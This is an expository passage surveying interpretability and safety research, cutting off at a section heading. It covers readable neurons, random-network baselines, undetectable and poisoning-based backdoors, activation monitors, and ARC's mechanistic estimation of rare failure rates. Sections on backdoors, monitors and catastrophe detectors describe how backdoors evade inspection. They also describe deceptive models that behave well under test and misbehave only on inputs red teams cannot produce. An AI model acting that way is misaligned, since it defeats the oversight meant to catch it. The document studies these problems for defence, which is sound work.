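The last layer of InceptionV1 had almost no readable neurons. Cammarata retrained the model with architectural improvements that have since become common, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also readable. The smaller versions used broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated concepts.

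A neuron's triggers can also look like a random mixture because of how the neuron developed during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think its triggers were unrelated.

A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and Cammarata treats these two poles separately. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. A 2023 project at OpenAI, which Cammarata started, found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The Qwen3-32B percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the researcher includes.

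The experiments come from a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, in which Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. For each token, the researchers switched off the 92.2% of neurons with the weakest activations in those experts. The model's loss, its average error in predicting text, rose by only 2.9%.

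They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and checked the descriptions in three ways:

- An AI judge that read the description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- The researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage to the model's predictions.
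- Using the descriptions, the agents wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

These tests are more convincing than a plausible label because a wrong description could fail them. But random text is an easy comparison, so a description such as "Colorado" could pass without distinguishing passages about Colorado from those about Utah.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what a neuron does to the output as well as at what activates it. Each neuron adds its activation *a* times a fixed vector *w* to a running total that passes from layer to layer:

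*h* → *h* + *a*(*x*)*w*.

The input *x* changes only the size and sign of *a*, while *w* stays the same. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to seemingly unrelated questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John".

Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to translate such vectors into words. It averages, over many positions in a text, how a small change at one layer would affect the model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. A neuron's vector also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to that fact. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that noisy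 positions distort the average, and they offer an improved version of the J-lens.

If neurons are readable, researchers may not need a second network to translate them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that explanations built from neurons can be as sparse as those built from autoencoder features. Using the original neurons also avoids the error introduced by an autoencoder's imperfect copy, which was one of DeepMind's complaints.

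### What readable neurons would settle

Readable neurons would make known failures easier to explain, and they can also reveal what ordinary tests miss. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the originals, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so a model could pass a knowledge test and still become dangerous after a small change.

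Knowing what every neuron does would still not show where safe behaviour ends. In Katz and colleagues' logic-puzzle network, for example, the unit for each clause has an exact meaning, but verification is NP-complete because of how the units combine.

Real models have far more combinations. For each token, Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts, and there are about 10<sup>486</sup> ways to choose them. Most combinations never occur, but the neurons' descriptions do not show which ones occur or what the model does when they do.

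The problem does not shrink as models grow, either. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed per token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the necessary share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Explaining a single word would therefore involve many more neurons in the largest model.

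Average loss is also a poor measure of rare failures. Suppose switching off the weak neurons made the loss 100 times as high on one passage in a million and changed nothing elsewhere. The average would rise by about 0.01%, far less than the 2.9% that these studies allow. Neurons that hardly matter on ordinary text could therefore matter a lot in the few cases where a model is dangerous. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a forum reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) treats the choice of text as central and recalls that the field originally hoped to anticipate unexpected behaviour in new situations.

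Even if only 2% to 4% of poles are unexplained, a model with a million neurons, and so two million poles, would still have 40,000 to 80,000 unexplained poles.

### Convincing explanations of random networks

An explanation can look good even when there is nothing to explain. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in emotional scenes and ran a standard analysis. Parts of its brain appeared to respond to the photographs because the researchers had deliberately left out a correction for making thousands of comparisons at once.

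*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gathers similar results for neural networks. Several popular methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random and have learned nothing. The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and to check whether the same method finds something equally good in random networks. If *k* of *B* random networks score at least as well as the trained one, the *p*-value is

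*p* = (1 + *k*)/(*B* + 1).

For example, if 12 of 100 random networks did at least as well, *p* would be 13/101, or about 0.13, which is weak evidence that the method found anything the network learned.

The paper applies this test to probes, small classifiers that read a piece of information from a model's activations. Probes could tell positive film reviews from negative ones in every layer of BERT, an older language model, much better than chance. But in no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those on 100 randomised versions of the network. Information in the words themselves can survive random layers, so a successful probe does not prove that the model computed what the probe reads.

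Some findings hold up when a trained model is compared with versions whose layers have been randomised. Probes for the latitude and longitude of places did significantly better in the trained model's final layers than in the randomised versions, though much of the information was already present before the first layer.

Even with random baselines, several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example, adapted here to refusals. Suppose a model refuses if either of two internal signals, *A* or *B*, is on, and every harmful request in the test set turns on both. If a researcher switches off only *B*, the refusals continue, so *A* seems to explain them. If the researcher switches off only *A*, *B* seems to explain them. Someone who settled on *B* would fail to predict that the model also refuses a harmless but unusual prompt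 that turns on only *A*. Turning on each signal separately would show that either is enough to cause a refusal, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions are needed.

### Planted behaviour that no efficient inspection can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some networks can contain backdoors that no efficient tool can detect. They imagine a client, such as a bank, that pays an outside company to train a classifier. The company returns one that works normally but contains a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get whatever answer they want by slightly changing any input.

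The theorem concerns an inspector who has the classifier's full description, including its weights and training data. For every efficient inspection method *A*, the difference

|Pr[*A* reports a backdoor in a tampered model] − Pr[*A* reports a backdoor in an honest model]|

is negligible. The inspector can therefore do practically no better than guess. Yet the tampered model has a very different safe operating region, because every input has a close neighbour that produces the wrong answer.

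The proof assumes that the dishonest company controls the random numbers used in training. It also assumes that certain mathematical problems, some of them related to modern cryptography, cannot be solved quickly, as experts believe. This strongest form of the theorem covers only two simple kinds of model, one of which is a ReLU network with a single hidden layer, and does not cover language models. Another version applies to any classifier, but it guarantees only that people cannot find the backdoor by querying the model. People who read the weights might still find it.

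The theorem also leaves open whether inspectors can find faults that nobody planted, since accidental faults have no designer trying to hide them. But it rules out a method that can always determine efficiently from a network's weights whether the network is safe.

More recent work shows that the worry does not apply to every backdoor. Attackers often plant backdoors by adding examples with false labels to the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a defender can reconstruct the trigger rule of any backdoor that relies only on such labels, because the defender's model can learn the rule from labelled examples just as the attacker's model did. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

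The defender needs the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used, including inputs that trigger the backdoor. Kaneko notes that access to the weights does not supply such examples. The result therefore helps a defender who has found parts of an unsafe region work out its extent, but it does not help them find a region that nobody has noticed.

### Monitoring for known warning signs

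Internals are more useful for the narrower task of detecting known warning signs while a model runs. The simplest activation monitor works like the threshold on the refusal direction, except that developers usually choose its direction by training on examples labelled safe or unsafe.

Researchers can build monitors from neurons without labelled examples. In Part 2 of their study, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activated them and what they added to the output, sometimes leaving the choice to a Claude agent. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

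Trained monitors make errors too, and false alarms add up when a monitor checks every step of a long task. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps in a harmless task and the monitor's errors are independent. A monitor with the 6.8% false-alarm rate of Uehara and colleagues' single polytope would raise at least one false alarm in 97% of such tasks. To keep that figure below 1%, it could flag at most about 0.02% of safe steps. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the monitor would miss more unsafe steps.

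Uehara and colleagues did not test unfamiliar kinds of harm, and DeepMind's experience with sparse autoencoders suggests that readable features do not automatically help with them. Nanda and colleagues describe a hypothetical lie detector that reacts only when a model explicitly admits to lying. It would score perfectly on a benchmark of such admissions but still miss a model that deceived strategically.

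## Computing failure rates from a network's weights

The Alignment Research Center, a research organisation, aims to estimate how often a network will fail when nobody has found an input that makes it fail. This is more ambitious than monitoring, which checks for warning signs that somebody has already described. The estimate would come from the network's weights instead of test runs. A developer could use it to learn how often a model leaves its safe operating region, but not where.

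### Deduction instead of sampling

The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on *N* random inputs and average the results. This is inductive, because it assumes untested inputs behave like the tested ones. A mechanistic estimate is deduced from the network's structure.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the difference between sampling and mechanistic estimation with a network that reads *n* bits. A rough argument from the network's structure puts its average output at 0. Someone then tries 100 inputs, and the network outputs 1 every time. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. The mechanistic estimate is 100/2<sup>*n*</sup>, because it includes the 100 known outputs but keeps the average at 0 for all other inputs until someone finds a structural reason for the result.

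That seems perverse for a truly random sample, but it makes more sense when a model may be behaving well only because it has recognised a test.

Structure can also greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate a failure rate. Suppose a catastrophe detector, which flags outputs that must never occur, fires only when three conditions hold at once. If each holds for one input in a million and the three are independent, the failure rate is 10<sup>−18</sup>. Measuring that rate directly would take about 10<sup>18</sup> runs, but measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million. This estimate relies on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true rate would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

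### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center conjectures that mechanistic estimates never have to be worse than sampling. With *N* runs, sampling has a mean squared error of Var/*N*, where Var is the variance of the network's output. The matching sampling principle states that every network architecture has a mechanistic estimator that can do at least as well in about the same computing time:

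average of (estimate − truth)² ≤ average of Var / *N*.

The estimator receives the weights and an explanation of their structure, which can be about as long as the weights. People don't need to understand the explanation, because only an algorithm uses it. In the conjecture, the network also takes a second input, a random context chosen only after the explanation is complete, so that the explanation can't simply state the answer. The averages run over that context.

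The intuition is that a network's behaviour always has a reason. Suppose a quick argument estimates a network's average output as 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. Sampling would reveal the difference after about 10,000 runs. One possible reason for it is that several parts of the network reuse the same inputs and so vary together, and the explanation can include this. Another is that only 10 of the input bits matter, and 49% of their 1,024 settings produce an output of 1. The explanation then specifies the 10 bits, and the estimator checks the settings.

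Matching the accuracy of sampling is easy when failures are rare. If the failure rate *p* is well below 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of samples, an estimator that always returns zero has a squared error of *p*², which is smaller than sampling's error of about *p*/*N*. The team expects a method that matches sampling on every network to beat it substantially on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit. The programme's value for safety depends on this expectation being correct, which the conjecture does not guarantee.

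### A ten-parameter network, worked through

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task. The best-studied ones take a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second-largest. If there are only two numbers, this is the position of the smaller one.

The two-number network has 10 parameters. It reads *x*<sub>0</sub> and then *x*<sub>1</sub>, and updates two hidden values after each. The team worked out by hand which weights would make it perfect. With those weights, the hidden values after the first number are max(0, *x*<sub>0</sub>) and max(0, −*x*<sub>0</sub>). After the second they are

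*h*<sub>1</sub> = max(0, *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>0</sub>),  *h*<sub>2</sub> = max(0, *x*<sub>0</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>).

The network's score for the first position is *h*<sub>1</sub> − *h*<sub>2</sub>, which equals *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>0</sub>, and its score for the second position is the negative of that. The smaller number therefore always gets the higher score.

Training found weights that are almost this good. Like other ReLU networks, the trained one is piecewise linear, and its pieces are six wedges that meet at the point (0, 0). In each wedge, the second score minus the first is

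Δ = *a*<sub>0</sub>*x*<sub>0</sub> − *a*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub>,

with positive *a*<sub>0</sub> and *a*<sub>1</sub> that differ from wedge to wedge. In four wedges the sign of Δ is always right. The other two contain the line *x*<sub>0</sub> = *x*<sub>1</sub>, where the correct answer changes. There *a*<sub>0</sub> and *a*<sub>1</sub> differ by about one part in 2<sup>11</sup>, or 2,048, so the network changes its answer along a slightly different line. It makes mistakes only between the two lines, when the numbers are within about 0.05% of each other.

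The angle between the lines is about 1/4,096 of a radian. The inputs follow a normal distribution that is the same in every direction, so the error rate is the share of a full circle that the two slivers between the lines take up:

2 × (1/4,096) / (2*π*) ≈ 1/13,000.

The calculated error rate is very close to the one the team measured by running the network. The calculation took a few arithmetic operations, while estimating the rate to within about 10% by sampling would take more than a million runs. The calculation also gives the boundary's exact location.

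The team judges whether such an explanation is complete by counting how much it leaves to coincidence. Each yes-or-no fact that the analysis had to look up in the weights counts as one bit. The signs and sizes of the parameters account for 14 bits, comparing *a*<sub>0</sub> with *a*<sub>1</sub> in four wedges accounts for 4, and their near-equality in the other two accounts for 22 (11 each). The total of 40 bits is plausibly no more than was needed to select these weights during training, so the team considers the network fully understood.

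### Why 432 parameters are too many

| Parameters | Length of sequence | Accuracy after training | Accuracy of a handmade network | Best mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% | Far cheaper than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | About as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% | None that matches sampling |

The number of linear pieces can grow exponentially as the sequence gets longer. For the 32-parameter network, the team used approximate symmetries to avoid checking every piece separately. They believe they more or less understand this network, but they are less sure of that than they are for the smaller one.

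The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden neurons and updates them ten times, which allows up to 2<sup>160</sup> on/off patterns, or about 10<sup>48</sup>. The team therefore looked for neurons with recognisable jobs. Neurons 2 and 4 together keep track of the largest number so far:

- Neuron 2 holds the largest number before the latest one arrived.
- Neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised that maximum.

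For the sequence 3, 5, 4, neuron 2 takes the values 0, 3 and 5, and neuron 4 takes the values 3, 2 and 0. Their sum is always the running maximum. Three other neurons compute similar quantities, including maxima that leave out one position. These maxima are useful for the task because the second-largest number becomes the maximum when the largest is left out.

This explains five of the 16 neurons. Most of the other 11 have many strong connections and are harder to separate. The descriptions of the five are also approximate, and the errors matter more as the neurons become more complex. The team used the same idea to build a network by hand, with 22 hidden neurons and 99% accuracy, but could not match most of the trained neurons to the handmade ones.

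Most importantly, someone who knows what neurons 2 and 4 do still cannot calculate from the weights that the network is right 95.3% of the time. The Alignment Research Center has posed this as an open challenge and would consider an estimate as good as sampling a major breakthrough. Large language models can easily do the same task, so fully understanding one would almost certainly require methods that make this network easy to understand.

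### Pushing a distribution through the layers

Analysing neurons by hand will not scale to a large model, so the programme needs an algorithm. Its main algorithm, cumulant propagation, starts with a statistical description of the activations at the input and updates it layer by layer, without running the network on any input.

Cumulants are numbers that summarise a probability distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. The third- and higher-order cumulants are all zero for a normal distribution, and they measure how far other distributions depart from it.

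Each layer requires two updates. Multiplying by the weight matrix *W* is easy: a mean *μ* becomes *Wμ*, a covariance matrix *Σ* becomes *WΣW*<sup>T</sup>, and higher-order cumulants follow similar rules. The ReLU is harder because it distorts the distribution, so the algorithm replaces the ReLU with a polynomial approximation and keeps cumulants only up to some maximum order.

A small network shows what this gains and loses. Let *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> be independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

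*h*<sub>1</sub> = max(0, *x*<sub>1</sub>),  *h*<sub>2</sub> = max(0, *x*<sub>2</sub>),  *y* = max(0, *h*<sub>1</sub> − *h*<sub>2</sub>).

Each hidden value has a mean of 1/√(2*π*) ≈ 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. Their difference therefore has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.682. If that difference were normal, the average of *y* would be 0.399 × √0.682 ≈ 0.329.

The true average is 0.282, so this estimate is 17% too high. The difference is exactly zero whenever both inputs are negative, which happens a quarter of the time, so it isn't normally distributed. Including the fourth-order cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.313, which is still 11% too high.

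A wider layer improves the simple estimate much more. When the layer has 256 hidden values, each with its own input, and the network adds half of them and subtracts the other half, the total is very close to normally distributed. The estimate is then only about 0.04% too high.

### Two layers that compute the same bit

Updating the description one layer at a time discards information about how the network computed each value. The Alignment Research Center gives an example in which this ruins the estimate.

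Let *h* be a pseudorandom function, which returns 0 or 1 by a fixed rule so complicated that the result looks like a coin flip. The first layer outputs both the input *x* and *h*(*x*). The second layer computes *h*(*x*) again and outputs 1 if the two values of *h*(*x*) match. They always match, so the true average output is 1.

A layer-by-layer model cannot represent how *h*(*x*) depends on *x*, so it treats the first result as a coin flip. It treats the repeated calculation at the second layer as another independent coin flip. Two such flips agree half the time, so the estimate is 0.5.

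The error grows quickly with the number of such comparisons. If a network outputs 1 only when 20 pairs all agree, and they always do, the layer-by-layer estimate of the probability that it outputs 1 is 0.5<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a million, although the true probability is 1.

Because both layers perform the same calculation, the remedy is to treat *h*(*x*) as one coin flip that appears twice. This means describing all the layers together. But if the description allows combinations of activations that no input can produce, it may wrongly predict that a consistency check inside the network will sometimes fail. If it allows only combinations that some input produces, the estimate can be overconfident.

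Suppose half of a family of functions always output 0, and the other half output 1 on exactly one of *N* inputs. If nobody can efficiently tell which kind a given function is, a sensible estimate of its average output is 1/(2*N*). But a description that allows only actual activations cannot give that estimate without first finding the special input. The Alignment Research Center therefore suggests tracking summary quantities such as cumulants, even if no actual distribution has those values.

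### Rare outputs in small transformers

The organisation's early experiments used small but real language models. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested trained transformers with one, two and four layers. They gave each model random tokens of one kind, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish word fragments, and tried to estimate how often it would rank a chosen token as the most likely to come next. They ran each model 4.3 billion times on each kind of input to establish the true probabilities, which lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs.

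The better activation method records the model's final activation in each of *n* runs and splits it into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. If the parts are also independent, any first part could occur with any second part. Recombining them gives *n*² artificial activations, or 4.3 billion from 65,536 runs. The method then computes the share of these that would produce the chosen token.

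This method beat ordinary sampling, which almost never produced the token at that budget. But it did worse than importance sampling, which draws inputs likely to cause the rare output and then corrects for having favoured them. A simpler activation method, which fitted a normal distribution to the model's scores, was barely better than guessing the same number every time.

Importance sampling works only if it can find inputs that produce the rare output. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, which is a 256-bit code. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input with a given hash, but treating the hash as random gives an estimate of about 1 in 2<sup>256</sup> for the probability of that hash. An activation method could in principle handle such cases.

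The experiment covered only a single output token and inputs whose tokens were independent. Harmful behaviour usually takes many tokens, and real prompts are not random strings. The activation methods also relied on sample runs, so they were not fully mechanistic.

### Wide networks that nobody has trained

The clearest success was on simpler networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, plain networks in which each layer feeds the next. It estimated each particular network's average output over random inputs from the network's weights, which were also random, as they are before training begins.

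The team proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, their best algorithm needs *n* times fewer operations than sampling, where *n* is the number of units per layer. The proof ignores constant factors and covers networks with polynomial activation functions. It applies to the average error over many random networks, so it doesn't guarantee the error on any single network.

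The experiments used ReLUs. With 256 units per layer, the advantage depended strongly on depth:

- With two hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000.
- With four, they beat it by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and in some cases by more than 100.
- With eight, they did worse than sampling once they included fourth-order cumulants.

The algorithm succeeded partly because Wu and colleagues changed it to handle a unit's relationship with itself separately from its relationships with other units. In a wide random network, two different units are only weakly correlated, so ignoring the finer details of their relationship causes little error. But a unit is perfectly correlated with itself, and there the same shortcut causes an error that does not shrink as the network gets wider. When they removed the separate handling and a related correction,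 the algorithm no longer performed as well as sampling in wide networks.

The test most relevant to safety was on rare events. The team replaced the final ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 when a value exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output became a probability. Their algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs. With that much computation, sampling is worse than guessing zero for events rarer than about 1 in 5,695. The algorithm's typical error stayed below 30% for events 100 times rarer than that, or about 1 in 570,000. It beat every other method tested until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than 1 in 5,695.

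These comparisons count arithmetic operations rather than running time. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the algorithms often took longer to run than sampling, because the team had not seriously tried to optimise them for the hardware.

The larger limitation is that these networks were untrained. Their inputs were random numbers instead of text, and the rare event was a value above 3 instead of a harmful answer. The result shows that weights can be used to compute a failure rate that sampling cannot measure, but it shows this only for weights with no learned structure.

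### A stronger conjecture that failed

The results on random networks gave the team hope that mechanistic estimates could always beat sampling by at least a little. They measured this by summing an estimator's squared errors as its budget grows. For sampling, the squared errors are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum has no limit. The stronger conjecture was that some mechanistic estimator always has a finite sum, which requires its errors to shrink slightly faster than sampling's.

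In December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample that disproves one formal version of the stronger conjecture and makes the main version very likely false. The team checked the counterexample in Lean, a proof checker. It does not refute the matching sampling principle, which requires mechanistic estimators only to do as well as sampling.

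The setback matters because "mechanistic" still has no formal definition. If every problem had a mechanistic estimator that strictly beat sampling, researchers could have asked AI systems to search for estimators that beat sampling, which a computer can check. Hilton and colleagues still find this test a useful guide in some cases. But it was never a perfect substitute for a definition, because quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread sample points more evenly than random draws, often beat random sampling without being mechanistic.

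The matching sampling principle is a bold claim and remains unproved. Wu and colleagues point out that it would let someone estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about their strategies, without having them play a game.

### From random weights to trained ones

Cumulant propagation is efficient on a wide random network because the higher-order cumulants matter little there, so the algorithm can drop them. A layer of 256 units has 65,536 second-order cumulants, about 17 million third-order ones and about 4.3 billion fourth-order ones. Training breaks the assumption that the higher orders matter little, because it can make a particular higher-order cumulant important.

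For example, five units can vary so that any four look independent, even though those four completely determine the fifth. Only a fifth-order cumulant would reveal the link, and a layer of 256 units has about a trillion of those. If a network became dangerous only when this combination occurred, an algorithm that stopped at the fourth order could miss the danger.

The Alignment Research Center hopes to solve this by giving the estimator advice about which higher-order cumulants to track, and updating the advice at every step of training. It compares the plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case. The center does not yet have a rule for carrying a good estimate from one training step to the next. The advice might describe the trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution, so that the existing methods would apply to them.

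Nobody has yet made this work for a fully trained network. In 2025 the team made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the last set of weights is trained. The problem remains unsolved even for random networks when they are deep. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026) invited outsiders to improve on the algorithms for random networks with eight hidden layers, with at least $100,000 in prizes planned.

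Alignment Research Center (ARC) researcher Michael Winer writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that the team does not fully understand any non-trivial example of turning learned structure into advice. He says that good toy examples would be a huge win and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag."

### The hardness objection

Nobody knows a fast way to compute exact failure rates for every network, as Katz and colleagues' hardness proof implies. The Alignment Research Center accepts this and agrees that even approximate answers are probably infeasible in the worst case, but it argues that a reasonable estimate can still be easy to make.

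In a 3-SAT puzzle with *C* clauses, each containing three different variables, a random true-or-false setting of the variables satisfies any one clause with probability 7/8. If the clauses were independent, it would satisfy all of them with probability (7/8)<sup>*C*</sup>. For one example with three clauses and five variables, this estimate is 0.67. The true probability is 0.625, because 20 of the 32 possible settings work.

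The estimate improves when it accounts for variables that clauses share. Suppose one variable appears in 20 clauses and is never negated. Half of all random settings make that variable true, which satisfies all 20 clauses at once. Accounting for this raises the estimate about sevenfold. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) presents more refined estimates for random 3-SAT puzzles, and these are competitive with sampling.

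Training selects a network's weights for a purpose, so treating them as random would give a very poor estimate of its failure rate. But training is efficient and has all the information it needs to select those weights. The Alignment Research Center therefore hopes to run an estimator alongside training, starting from the estimate for random weights and updating it with the same information that training uses. The estimator would only have to use as much information as training did, not solve every hard estimation problem.

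A model might fail exactly when its input solves a particular 3-SAT puzzle. If training built the puzzle around a known solution, an estimator that followed training could use that solution too. If the puzzle arose by chance, the estimator would use the average failure rate for random puzzles. That could be far too low for this model, and an attacker might later find a solution. The approach is therefore better suited to detecting models that misbehave deliberately than to ruling out accidental failures.

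Following the training process could also help find backdoors like those of Goldwasser and colleagues, which no efficient inspection of the finished weights can find. Winer raises a broader version of this problem, noting that most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing beyond what its inputs and outputs show. He proposes recording structure as training adds it to the weights. This would help a developer who runs the training, but not a customer who receives only the finished model.

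The computing cost of finding the explanation could be acceptable. One version of the matching sampling principle requires that the search take at most a constant multiple of the training time. The Alignment Research Center considers doubling the computing bill a small price for avoiding a catastrophe. It is still a conjecture that such an explanation exists for a large trained model.

### What counts as a catastrophe

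An estimator needs a precisely defined event, so the catastrophe detector must itself be a program. The model and the detector then form one larger network that outputs 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. Wu and Hilton show how the informal idea of buggy code, for example, could be made precise by defining it as any code for which GPT-4 ends its answer with "YES" when asked whether the code contains bugs.

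A developer could run such a detector, if one existed, on every output, but the Alignment Research Center assumes that this would take too many resources. It also notes that when the detector blocks an action in a high-stakes situation, there may be no safe alternative. An estimate would instead let the developer train the model beforehand to lower its estimated failure rate. Ordinary training could miss a rare catastrophe that never appears in the examples.

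The default plan is to use a weaker AI model that the developer trusts as the detector and to give it advantages. It could spend longer on each proposed action, question the stronger model about the action and run experiments to check the answers. It could also flag any part of the action that it does not understand.

The detector can miss some catastrophes, and the estimate can be imprecise. Suppose an action counts as catastrophic only if it exceeds the limits on 20 separate measures, and a harmless model exceeds each limit independently 1% of the time. Its failure rate would be (1/100)<sup>20</sup>, or 10<sup>−40</sup>. A deceptive model that waits for real opportunities might fail on one in a trillion test inputs, a rate of 10<sup>−12</sup>. An estimate that was wrong by a factor of a billion could still be used to distinguish the two models.

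Two kinds of detector error would defeat the method. If the detector cannot recognise certain catastrophes and the stronger model can identify which ones, a deceptive model could look as safe as a harmless one. If harmless models often produce strange outputs that the detector mistakes for catastrophes, the false alarms could hide the difference between harmless and deceptive models.

### Which inputs the estimate covers

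An estimator also needs a description of the inputs, and nobody has a formula for what people ask a chatbot. Wu and colleagues avoided the problem by using random numbers as inputs. Winer proposes to estimate the mix of real inputs from examples and to deduce only the model's behaviour from its weights. The examples are needed because analysing the weights would not reveal, for instance, how often people ask for homework help.

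This partly reintroduces the inductive method, but he argues it is safe here. Training has optimised the model to look good and may have taught it to fool people, while nothing comparable has shaped the questions people ask. He adds that the team has spent very little time on the details.

Attackers are an exception, because they choose inputs to cause failures. The Alignment Research Center suggests treating a red team, a group that attacks a model to find its weaknesses, as a random process for producing inputs. Even if the team has never succeeded, its procedure may have some small chance of success, and an estimator could in principle calculate that chance. A real attacker with a better procedure would have a higher chance of success than the red team.

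A deceptive model could also wait to misbehave until it receives an input that no red team can produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects somebody to solve after its release. If the developer's assumed inputs give that solution no probability, a perfect estimate of the failure rate on those inputs would be zero, and the model would still fail in use. The only remedy the Alignment Research Center offers is to include in the estimate everything the model knows about its future inputs, which nobody yet knows how to do.

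## Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Nobody can yet compute a trained language model's failure rate from its weights, so developers have to estimate it from test runs. Counting failures works badly when they are rare (see the 3/*n* rule). But a query can reveal more than whether the model failed on it once. Suppose a model always refuses one request and refuses another 9,999 times in 10,000. If each is tested once, the model will almost certainly pass both tests, even though the second request will eventually get a harmful answer if it is repeated.

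Jones and colleagues forecast failures that do not appear in a small test set. They measure how close each test query comes to causing a failure, then extrapolate from the worst few to the far larger number of queries a model receives after release.

### Elicitation probability and deployment risk

For a deployment with *n* queries, Jones and colleagues derive three measures of risk from each query's elicitation probability *p*(*x*), the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour:

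- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the *n* queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold *τ*.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once: 1 − (1 − *p*(*x*<sub>1</sub>)) × … × (1 − *p*(*x*<sub>*n*</sub>)).

Worst-query risk and aggregate risk can differ widely. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 0.00001, the worst-query risk is 0.00001 and no query exceeds a threshold of 0.5. But the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one query elicits the behaviour, is 1 − 0.99999<sup>100,000</sup>, or about 0.63. A single query with an elicitation probability of 0.63 among 99,999 harmless ones would produce about the same aggregate risk, but the worst-query risk would be 0.63.

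If *τ* is the tolerance that defines the safe operating region, the behaviour frequency is the share of queries that fall outside that region.

Much of the risk often comes from the tail, the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let *Q*(*n*) be the level that only one query in *n* reaches:

Pr[*p*(*x*) ≥ *Q*(*n*)] = 1/*n*.

Jones and colleagues then use *Q*(*n*) to forecast the worst-query risk among *n* queries. Their forecast of the behaviour frequency is 1/*n* for the *n* at which *Q*(*n*) equals *τ*. To forecast the aggregate risk, they simulate a deployment, drawing the extreme elicitation probabilities from the forecast and the rest from the test results.

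### Fitting a line to the ten worst queries

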